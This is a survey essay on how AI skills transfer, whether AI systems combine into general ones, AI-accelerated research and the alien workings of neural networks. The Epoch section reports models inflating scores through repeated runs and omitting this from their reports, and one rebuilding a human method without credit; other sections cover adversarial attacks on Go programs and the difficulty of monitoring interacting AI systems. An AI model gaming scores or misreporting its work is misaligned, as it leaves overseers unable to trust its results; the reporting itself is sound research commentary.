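Companies cannot score every task, so it matters a great deal whether practice on the ones they can score improves the rest.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that many had improved at mathematics but not elsewhere. They suspected that this depended on the training method, so they trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in two ways on the same mathematics problems. One version imitated a stronger model's worked solutions, while the other used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

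| Average score on four tests (%) | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Less reasoning (conversation, following instructions and similar) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

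Both versions learned mathematics, but the one trained by imitation lost more than half its score on the everyday language tests. On one of these tests, which measures how well a model follows instructions, its score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the score of the version trained with reinforcement learning was almost unchanged at 70.0%.

Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation learning because it changes the model less. They measured how far each kind of training shifted the network's internal activity. On mathematics problems, the shift was 8.5 for reinforcement learning and 19.2 for imitation. But on the everyday tests, where the model trained by imitation did so badly, the shifts were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, so the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation.

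Gains like these can overstate how much a model's reasoning has improved. A model fresh from pretraining often fails a test because it doesn't give its answers in the expected form, and almost any further training can fix that. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its score on MATH-500, a general mathematics test, rose from 13% to 65%. On GSM8K, a school arithmetic test where the model already gave its answers in the right form, its score rose only from 83% to 88%, and imitation alone brought no improvement. The 5-point gain is probably a better guide to how much the model's reasoning improved.

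Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, studied tasks that have no correct answer. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies were trained on mathematics, with a program checking the answers. Others were trained on open-ended conversation, with scores from a *reward model*, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
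|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Half of each, scored by a reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |

Training the model on mathematics made it much better at programming. This also made the model better at conversation, but only about half as good as training on conversation did. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored no better at conversation, at 30.3. More training on checkable questions therefore doesn't seem to replace practice on open-ended tasks. Another AI judged the conversation test, so these scores measure its preferences, which only roughly match what people value.

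Training on conversation improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. This is odd, because a few thousand chat prompts can't have taught it much algebra. More likely, the chat training helped the model use mathematics it had already learned in pretraining.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, suggest the same explanation for their results with this model. They think pretraining had covered a lot of mathematics but little logic and few puzzles. They trained separate copies on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, and every kind of training raised the mathematics score by 18 to 26 points. The logic problems were about an island where some people always lie and the others always tell the truth. Training on these problems raised the logic score from 21% to 98%, but training on mathematics raised it only to 30%. Puzzle training raised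 the puzzle score from 2% to 29%, while every other kind of training raised it by less than 4 points.

The gains in mathematics are probably inflated. Yang and colleagues' model scored about 40% before training, while Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% for the same untrained model on the same test. None of Yang and colleagues' trained copies in that comparison scored as high as 71.6%. Yang and colleagues' results on logic are more convincing, because a model that had only learned to present its answers properly would not go from 21% to 98%.

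Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Training on mathematics made them better at picking computer programs, but training on programs hardly helped with mathematics. One suggested reason is that the tests used to check programs are unreliable. A faulty program can pass a short list of tests, and a correct one can fail because of a formatting problem.

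Mathematics and code may not be the best training subjects for transfer. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 100 simple games drawn as grids of text symbols. The model then scored 63.5% on a separate collection of reasoning problems, higher than versions trained on mathematics or code. A game requires a player to act on incomplete information and deal with the consequences, which a single mathematics problem doesn't. But this result comes from one comparison on a single collection of problems.

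These are mostly very small models. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a large one, Kimi K2.7 Code, which has about a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. The reward was the share of requirements the model met, or zero if it broke anything that had worked in the existing program.

The model improved on all six programming benchmarks tested, four of which were released after its training tasks had been collected. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing programs, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, which gives a model up to ten hours to work on a complete system, it went from solving one task in 20 to solving five in 20, although it had never trained on tasks that long.

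Mehta and colleagues then compared the model's work before and after training. Before training, it usually had enough knowledge to do the tasks, and a typical failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. It lost points by leaving out a requirement or checking only the cases its program could handle. After training, it was more likely to work through the whole specification and test its result properly. These habits are also useful in office work, and earlier work by the same group suggests they can transfer between fields. Training another model on office tasks that involved no programming raised its score on a programming benchmark from 20.5% to 26.3%. The researchers work at Surge AI, which builds training tasks of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

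The experiments suggest that some working habits transfer quite widely, but that a model has to practice on similar problems to get good at an unfamiliar kind. Better habits would help with several of the faults Epoch's staff found, such as settling for a first attempt, but wouldn't necessarily give a model better taste.

### Do models learn worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem is more basic. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, he said models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first, only more so.

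Sutskever accepts that evolution gives people a head start in sight and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming from relatively few examples, and evolution can't have prepared them for those.

In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, Kruer (2026) similarly claims that models in use generalise well only to tasks very close to those they trained on, and that a small change to a familiar task can make them fail or cheat. Bhatia's model is an extreme example, since it trained on a million solved puzzles and still couldn't finish one that a six-year-old could.

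The best evidence against Sutskever's view is AI performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. In April 2026, Metz reported that an average untrained person could solve all of them and that leading AI systems had mastered none. By September, GPT-6 Astra was beating people on nearly every level. That would be a clear case of learning something new from little experience, but outsiders don't know how many similar puzzles OpenAI used in training. If it used thousands, Astra did well because of extensive practice, like the student who practiced for 10,000 hours.

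Some evidence also suggests that neural networks don't always need huge amounts of data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 of the original ARC puzzles. After an hour and a half of training on one graphics card, the network scored 44%, about 20 points below the human average. The same design scored only 7% on the harder second version and can do nothing except ARC puzzles, so the result shows what is possible in one narrow area.

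Sutskever's claim seems right about training. No one has shown a large model reaching a person's level in a new profession with only as much practice as a person gets. The claim is less convincing about what a trained model can learn within its context window, where the best models now pick up the rules of a new game very quickly. But they lose what they learn there once the text is gone, unless something saves it.

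### Will the gaps last?

Toner expects them to last for some time, and gives four reasons.

First, some results are hard to check. It takes years to learn whether a business strategy was good, and it is hard even to define the right set of summer camps for two children.

Toner's second reason is that a model often can't access the information it needs. All the code for a program fits into a context window. But a colleague of Toner's who manages grants at Georgetown University has to use several awkward computer systems, know which guidance is out of date, and know whom to call for an exception. An AI built for this job at Georgetown would probably need rebuilding for another university.

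Another obstacle is people who work against the system. A scientist's AI assistant works with people who want it to succeed, but a system on the open internet meets people who want to trick it, and a military system faces an enemy. The last obstacle is physical work, which is part of even some jobs done mostly from a desk, such as event planning.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that an AI's usefulness also depends on the consequences of its mistakes. An AI that writes research reports is more useful than one that shops, partly because a user can ignore a bad paragraph more easily than return a bad purchase.

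On this view, AI will become extraordinarily good at software and mathematics in the next few years, while people still handle grants, suppliers and laboratory equipment. Teams of people and AI would stay useful for a long time, because people can make up for the AI's weaknesses. Toner expects AI to master such tasks at different times and thinks the order will matter.

Other people think companies will simply train AI on whatever it is bad at, and the experiments give them some support. Mehta and colleagues needed only 1,700 tasks, and Yin and colleagues improved conversation without any correct answers. In Metz's article, the economist Alex Imas says that "the valleys in the technology are closing", and many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 have gone. Fixing one weakness can also have a large effect if it was holding back everything else, as Mollick (2025) says of bottlenecks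 in *The Shape of AI*.

Kruer agrees that companies can now teach a model almost any specific task, as long as someone can define what counts as doing it well. But defining a task so exactly that a model can't cheat is expensive, because it takes someone who knows the subject and is also good at writing specifications, and few people are both. In processor design, by Kruer's account, a typical project has about three engineers who specify and test the chip for every one who designs it. A reward model avoids some of this work, but it learns what people like. That is fine for a chat answer but much less useful for a business plan, because the plan people like best may still lose money.

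If the companies can afford all this, models should get better at accountancy and law before they get better at poetry or the procedures of a single university. They would still have trouble with tasks nobody had thought to include in the training.

A third possibility is *continual learning*, in which a model keeps learning from experience after release. Sutskever imagines a superintelligence as closer to a very bright fifteen-year-old than to a finished expert. It would know little about most jobs at first but could learn any of them by doing it. Companies wouldn't have to foresee every gap, because the AI could learn Georgetown's grant system the way Toner's colleague did. With self-directed learning, it would also notice what it was bad at and choose what to practice.

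A serious problem with existing methods is that new learning can damage old learning. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38% to 25%. When they trained it on mathematics first, its science score reached 41%. A developer can experiment with the order of the lessons, but an AI at work has to learn from them in whatever order they come. It would also need some way to tell good lessons from bad ones, because colleagues don't give a numerical score after every task, and some people may try to teach it the wrong thing.

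Sutskever estimated that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away. If he is right, memory and judgment may improve only slowly for several years, and then many gaps could close quickly. The earliest sign would probably be an AI that is clearly better at a job after three months than in its first week, without anyone retraining it or improving its instructions.

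## How separate skills could combine into a general system

An AI that learned on the job could fill its gaps one at a time. A group of savant systems might be general even if none of its members were, just as a hospital performs surgery, dispenses drugs and washes linen though no one employee does all three. People could assemble such a group on purpose, or it could form unplanned as systems interact on the internet. An AI that was good only at AI research might also build a general system.

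### Drexler's AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea of deliberate assembly in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He criticised the habit of picturing very capable AI as a single mind pursuing goals, and proposed a different model called *Comprehensive AI Services*. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers a limited result for some task, using limited resources and time. For example, translating a contract by five o'clock is a service, but making a company as profitable as possible isn't, because that job has no end.

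The services are comprehensive because they include AI development. If a customer needs something that no existing service can do, the development services build a new one. The whole collection can therefore take on any task, although each part stays bounded. It could outdo people at every task on a list without containing a single superintelligent mind. Drexler allows for agents as one product among others, but denies that they are "a natural or necessary engine of progress", in a line quoted on the EA Forum.

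Critics reply that one integrated agent would outcompete the services. The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a customer who wants to earn money would rather hand over the whole job than keep deciding which tool to use next. An agent can also choose what to look up, what to try and what to learn from, so it should improve faster than a system that acts only on instructions. Handing work from one service to another also loses information. Someone arranging summer camps has to consider the budget, the bus route and one child's nut allergy together, and a booking service that never receives the allergy information may choose an otherwise excellent camp that isn't safe for that child.

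Drexler's model can partly accommodate this objection, since one of the services could be a planner that calls the others and works to a deadline. It fits less well with how developers now build AI. It suggests a separate system for each task, which is how most AI products worked in 2019, but developers have since found it cheaper to pretrain one large model on almost everything and then adapt it.

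### Teams of agents

In many 2026 systems, a general model plans the work, calls tools such as a search engine, and hands parts of the job to other agents. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an elaborate example, designed to reduce faults such as deception in small language models. Four "librarian" agents first survey the literature. Five researcher agents then work in parallel, each proposing a training method, trying it for about half an hour and posting the result to a shared forum. Other agents check the code for cheating, and a separate program scores the trained model. The work lasts at most 48 hours.

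This division of labour closely resembles Drexler's, with limited jobs and limited time. But the researchers and monitors are all copies of one general model, Claude Opus 4.8, with different instructions. Using a team of copies adds time and attention, but the copies all have the same gaps in ability. A team of models from different companies could add abilities too. For example, the Claude models are strong at software engineering, where GPT-6.2 Astra is weak.

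A team of agents is more reliable when there is a way to catch mistakes. Suppose one agent solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time. If five agents try independently, at least one succeeds 92% of the time, but without a test that can recognise a correct answer, nobody knows which one to keep. The real figure would also be lower than 92%, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems. Now suppose a job has ten steps in a row, each done by a specialist that is right 95% of the time. If nobody catches the mistakes, the whole job comes out right only 60% of the time.

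*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving both the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents can examine revenue, costs and competitors at the same time, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than one agent. On a planning test based on the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. Agents that use their computing budget on messages have less left for the problem. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks, so better models may benefit less from working in teams.

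Combining models can make up for a skill that one lacks if another has it and the work divides neatly between them. It doesn't help much with a weakness that every current model shares, such as poor judgment about when a piece of work is good enough.

### The Global Brain Argument

Schneider thinks AI systems and people may combine without anyone planning it. Her Global Brain Argument has four premises.

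- **Hyperintelligence.** AI keeps getting smarter until there is at least one hyperintelligent system, meaning a savant system or a superintelligence.
- **Global brain.** At least one such system is a global brain. It has an integrated, worldwide presence on the internet, includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines, and is a *complex adaptive system*.
- **Nodes.** People become *dynamical nodes* in the global brain, which means that they both send it information and receive feedback from it.
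- **Membership.** If all this happens, the people connected in this way are part of a global brain.

She concludes that people who are "wired in" become part of a global brain. A phone is enough for this, so they don't need brain implants.

A complex adaptive system has many parts that adjust to one another without complete central control, like an economy or a flock of birds. Its behaviour is *weakly emergent*, meaning it arises from the parts but is unexpected given the rules they follow. Schneider suggests that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could become a global brain if its search, email, maps and document services keep growing more intelligent and more closely linked. She calls a global brain "leashed in" if an organisation controls it and "autonomous" if it sets its own goals.

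Schneider thinks the hyperintelligence and nodes premises are already true. In January 2025, she wrote that the global brain premise was hard to assess but likely to be true within five to ten years.

The evidence for the hyperintelligence premise is strong because today's language models count as savant systems, but it doesn't show whether savants combine. Schneider supports the nodes premise with the example of social media. An app records what a user watches and uses this to choose what comes next, which changes what the user watches. This is a real feedback loop between people and algorithms, but the premise is about nodes *in a global brain*, so it can't be true unless a global brain exists. The membership premise is close to a definition.

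The argument therefore depends on the global brain premise, which is mostly conjecture. Schneider shows that companies and governments have strong reasons to link their services, and that some companies have already done so, but she doesn't measure how closely the services are linked. She also suggests that governments may run secret "shadow megasystems", which would make the premise hard to confirm or refute.

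Even if the global brain premise were true, it wouldn't show that the network was more capable than its members. Traffic jams and bank runs also emerge from the actions of many people, and the collective behaviour is less intelligent than the individuals involved. Schneider went further in a later interview, telling the writer Eric Markowitz that superintelligence will come from savant-like systems linking together, but she didn't explain how one system's strengths would make up for another's weaknesses. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) discusses Moltbook, a social network where AI agents already converse with one another. Better evidence that a network can exceed its members would be an unplanned network that solved a problem its members couldn't solve alone or as an organised team.

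### The AI Megasystem Control Problem

Schneider's safety warning applies even if the network isn't especially intelligent. The traditional control problem concerns one AI that outthinks the people in charge of it, whereas the *AI Megasystem Control Problem*, which Schneider and Kyle Kilian named in 2023, concerns many interacting AI services. Different and often competing organisations build these services, so their safety efforts may not be compatible, and some users will try to subvert them. Schneider compares a company testing its own chatbot before release to studying a single bird to explain the behaviour of a flock.

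She also describes a *network identification problem*. Several AI networks may use the same app for different purposes, and some of the organisations involved may be hidden. Even specialists may then be unable to tell where a system begins and ends, which makes it difficult to monitor or shut down.

Schneider's main experimental example is a simulated game of hide-and-seek, in which two teams of OpenAI's agents learned to stockpile objects to gain an advantage over each other. The experiment shows that interacting agents can develop strategies their designers didn't plan. However, those agents learned by playing the same game repeatedly for a clear reward, while commercial chatbots interact on the internet after most of their training. Schneider fears that they will form alliances or power-seeking factions there, but nobody has shown that they do. The point about authority is much stronger,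 because no company or government controls all the services that interact.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs only a machine that excels at designing machines. Current systems already help build other models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. According to The Decoder, Sol worked from a fairly vague prompt. Yet OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that neither model reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

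METR spent 11 weeks studying the effect of AI assistance on AI development at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate of the pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

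Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, if each year's worth of progress at the old pace doubled the speed of research, the first year's worth would take 12 months, the second six and the third three. Because each would take half as long as the one before, any number of them would fit into two years.

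The parts of research that AI can't speed up may prevent this. Suppose 80% of a project is programming and running experiments, and 20% is choosing questions and judging results. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 3.6 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time, the project would go only five times as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports the same concern about tasks that are hard to automate. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but most of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the speedup also depends on how well AI does the other tasks.

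### Can AI invent a new method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. For comparison, Epoch used a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

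GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure was 35% before Epoch adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Sol's method also seemed to copy earlier work. Fable 5's result may understate its ability, because Anthropic had restricted what it could do in advanced AI research.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, which raises the best score by chance. If a useless method's score varies at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above average. Both models recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

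Newer models had probably seen the human method in training, but they didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after some experiments failed. So even when the models had the right idea, they had trouble making it work.

### Can AI answer an open question?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a less defined kind of research. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. Claude had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, and the original authors graded the resulting papers.

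The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and found the relevant literature, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. Before the test, nine of 11 colleagues had predicted that technical errors would stop the agents. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents gave up good ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent planned to compare three methods over at least 36 hours but settled on one after five hours. A reviewing agent accepted none of the drafts in about fifteen rounds of revision and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The researcher agents responded by adding caveats, although they should have started again. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

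Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that coordinates several agents. The system made many of the same mistakes and used up its budget in just over two days. Adding agents did not make up for its lack of judgment. The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The AI reviewers had no such bias, but they also judged the papers to be weak.

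### Is narrow research skill enough?

AI did much better in the study by Chen and colleagues, where success was clearly defined. The agents had to raise a small model's scores on three to five safety tests for one fault without making the model less capable. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The proposals covered seven faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human method, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

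The comparison favours the AI because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and because the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. But the improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models, so luck can't explain most of them.

Epoch's task also had a clear score, so the score alone doesn't explain the difference. Chen's agents could search through known techniques for one that worked, while Epoch wanted something as good as a new invention. Current AI systems that do research seem to be very good at searching for ways to improve a score, less good at inventing methods, and poor at deciding what would answer a question.

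A research savant may be enough to build a more general system. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. Pretraining suggests that it may depend on such research less than one would expect. Developers trained models to reduce a single number, the error in predicting text, and got systems that could do much more. A savant that could only reduce this error more efficiently might produce a broader successor without having good judgment itself.

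But much recent progress has come from new kinds of practice, and someone has to choose the tasks and decide how to score them. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned to a single test didn't generalise, so they used several. There are almost no good tests of taste or strategy, and a savant would improve whatever the bad ones measured. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that the results of hard-to-supervise research tasks may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The savant's developers could then wrongly believe they had closed a gap in its skills.

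Chen and colleagues propose that people build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the results. People and agents together could close many gaps that neither would close alone. An agent in their study cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so good tests would be the scarce resource.

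## In what sense machine intelligence is alien

People who write tests for AI have to guess where a system will fail, which is easier if it fails where a person would. Many writers warn that it won't, because AI is an *alien* intelligence. The word can mean several things. An AI might have an unfamiliar pattern of abilities, such as proving theorems while misreading photographs. It might have unfamiliar inner workings and reach an ordinary answer by a method no person would use. It might use concepts that match none of ours. Or it might pursue unfamiliar goals.

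An AI can be alien in one of these ways and ordinary in the others. A pocket calculator works in binary, but its numbers are the same as ours. A Go program has the same goal as its human opponent, but it may find moves that no human would consider. The uneven test scores of current systems show an unfamiliar pattern of abilities. The evidence about workings, concepts and goals is more mixed.

### The space of possible minds

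One argument for expecting AI to be alien is that minds could take many forms. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) begins with the philosopher Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the idea of such a space in 2008 with an imaginary map on which all humans fit into a tiny dot, because we share one brain design. "AI" covers nearly everything outside the dot, so two AIs could differ from each other more than either differs from us.

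Yudkowsky supported this by counting possible mind designs. A trillion bits can specify 2 to the power of a trillion different designs. Any one of them could disprove a claim that all minds behave in some way, or confirm a claim that at least one does.

Counting possible minds doesn't show which ones companies are likely to build, because nobody picks among them at random. Real data are far more regular than random strings, and the minds people train may likewise be far more alike than the range of possible minds suggests. Yudkowsky himself advised working out what a mind will do from how it is built, which is a reason to look at actual systems.

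The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan drew a different map in a 2016 essay, *Conscious Exotica*, with human-likeness on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other. A brick scores close to zero on both, and a person scores high on both. A robot that behaved like a person but had no inner experience would be human-like but not conscious. Shanahan's "exotic" minds are conscious but very unlike us. They would be hard to recognise, because we normally recognise other minds by dealing with them in a world we share.

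Chatbots are easy to deal with, which may mislead people about how human the underlying systems are. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shanahan and two colleagues described a chatbot as playing a character, much as an actor does. A system can produce a thoroughly human character without being human itself.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly call an intelligence *familiar* to the degree that it thinks like us, and *strange* to the degree that it doesn't. It is outwardly familiar if it acts like us on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, whose ancestors evolved in a very different environment. But even an octopus has a body and seeks food and a mate, so they consider AI the strangest intelligence people have yet met.

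That ranking depends on what one compares. An octopus is more like us in needing food, and a language model is more like us in being able to discuss a contract. Strangeness is as hard to put on a single scale as intelligence is. The distinction between outward and inward familiarity is more useful because researchers can test each one.

### Features people cannot see

The best-known evidence that AI works in strange ways comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make an AI fail. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier (a network that sorts pictures into categories) label a cat as a dog. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote researchers who concluded in 2015 that such classifiers were a "Potemkin village", a facade with no real grasp of the categories behind it.

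Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested another explanation, that the alteration adds genuine evidence of a dog which people can't see. They define a feature f as any number computed from a picture x. Let the label y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label, and *robustly useful* if it still does after the most damaging change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

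$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

Here ρ and γ are thresholds above zero. Suppose an attacker can shift any feature enough to lower its usefulness by 0.3. Snout length, with a usefulness of 0.8, would still have 0.5 after the attack. A faint texture with a usefulness of 0.1 would fall to −0.2 and point to the wrong animal. Ordinary training uses both features because it rewards anything that helps the model classify images.

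To find out whether such fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. For each photograph, they picked a category at random, altered the picture almost invisibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that category, and relabelled it to match. A person would see mislabelled pictures, such as a frog marked "truck". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on normal ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained normally.

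A stricter version of the experiment used the same wrong label for every picture in a category, so all the cats might be labeled dogs. A classifier that learned what people see would call real cats dogs and get almost everything wrong. The trained classifier got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from something people don't see.

The fragile features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that contain no useful information, and those look like plain errors. People can also detect some of what the machines respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them.

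Still, this is strong evidence of unfamiliar concepts, at least in image classifiers of that period. Chilson and Schwitzgebel read it as a sign that the classifiers respond reasonably but by an alien process. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people are unintelligent. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a classifier relies on features like these, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful to the classifier and meaningful to people.

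### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained an attacker to beat one of these programs, KataGo, by repeatedly playing against a frozen copy of it.

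The attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, or "visits", before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move. The attacker is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

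One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to do the same without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, an attacker and a defender trained against each other over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a *vision transformer*, a design closer to that of language models.

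| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023, different trick | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same program, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
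| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against attacks the programs had trained on but failed against new ones, most of which were the same trick with a larger ring or different stones inside it. A person would find all these variations about equally easy to defend against. The 91% attack instead made KataGo give away two stones for nothing, in a situation where the rule against repeating a board position stopped it from recapturing.

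Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs lack the concept of a ring, which amateurs pick up easily. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the researchers suspect the training method. A program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent who builds rings.

The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the attackers trained for a very long time against an opponent that could not learn from its defeats. Nobody can freeze a human champion this way, and one who lost to the same trick twice would soon change tactics. Part of KataGo's weakness is therefore that, like language models, it lacks lasting memory. But this can't explain all of it, because people handle the ring correctly the first time.

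KataGo's blind spot is alien in the sense that no strong human player has it. People can still understand it, since an expert learned to exploit it by reading through some games.

### Do models converge on the same concepts?

KataGo lacks a concept that every amateur has, but different AI systems may come to represent the world in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a beagle and the word "beagle" are different shadows of the same dog, and a good enough model of either might recover the same underlying structure.

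Inside a network, an input becomes a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. Two models' lists aren't directly comparable, so researchers compare which inputs each model places close together. Suppose an image model processes 1,000 photographs and a language model processes their captions. For each item i, the researcher finds its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and calculates the average overlap:

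$$\text{alignment}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

If k is 10 and the beagle has three neighbours in common in the two models, it contributes 0.3. With 1,000 items, chance would give about 0.01. Other measures, such as *centered kernel alignment*, compare the whole arrangement of points, including items that are far apart. A more practical test is *model stitching*, in which a researcher connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and sees whether the hybrid still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this as a check on whether one model's representations can stand in for another's.

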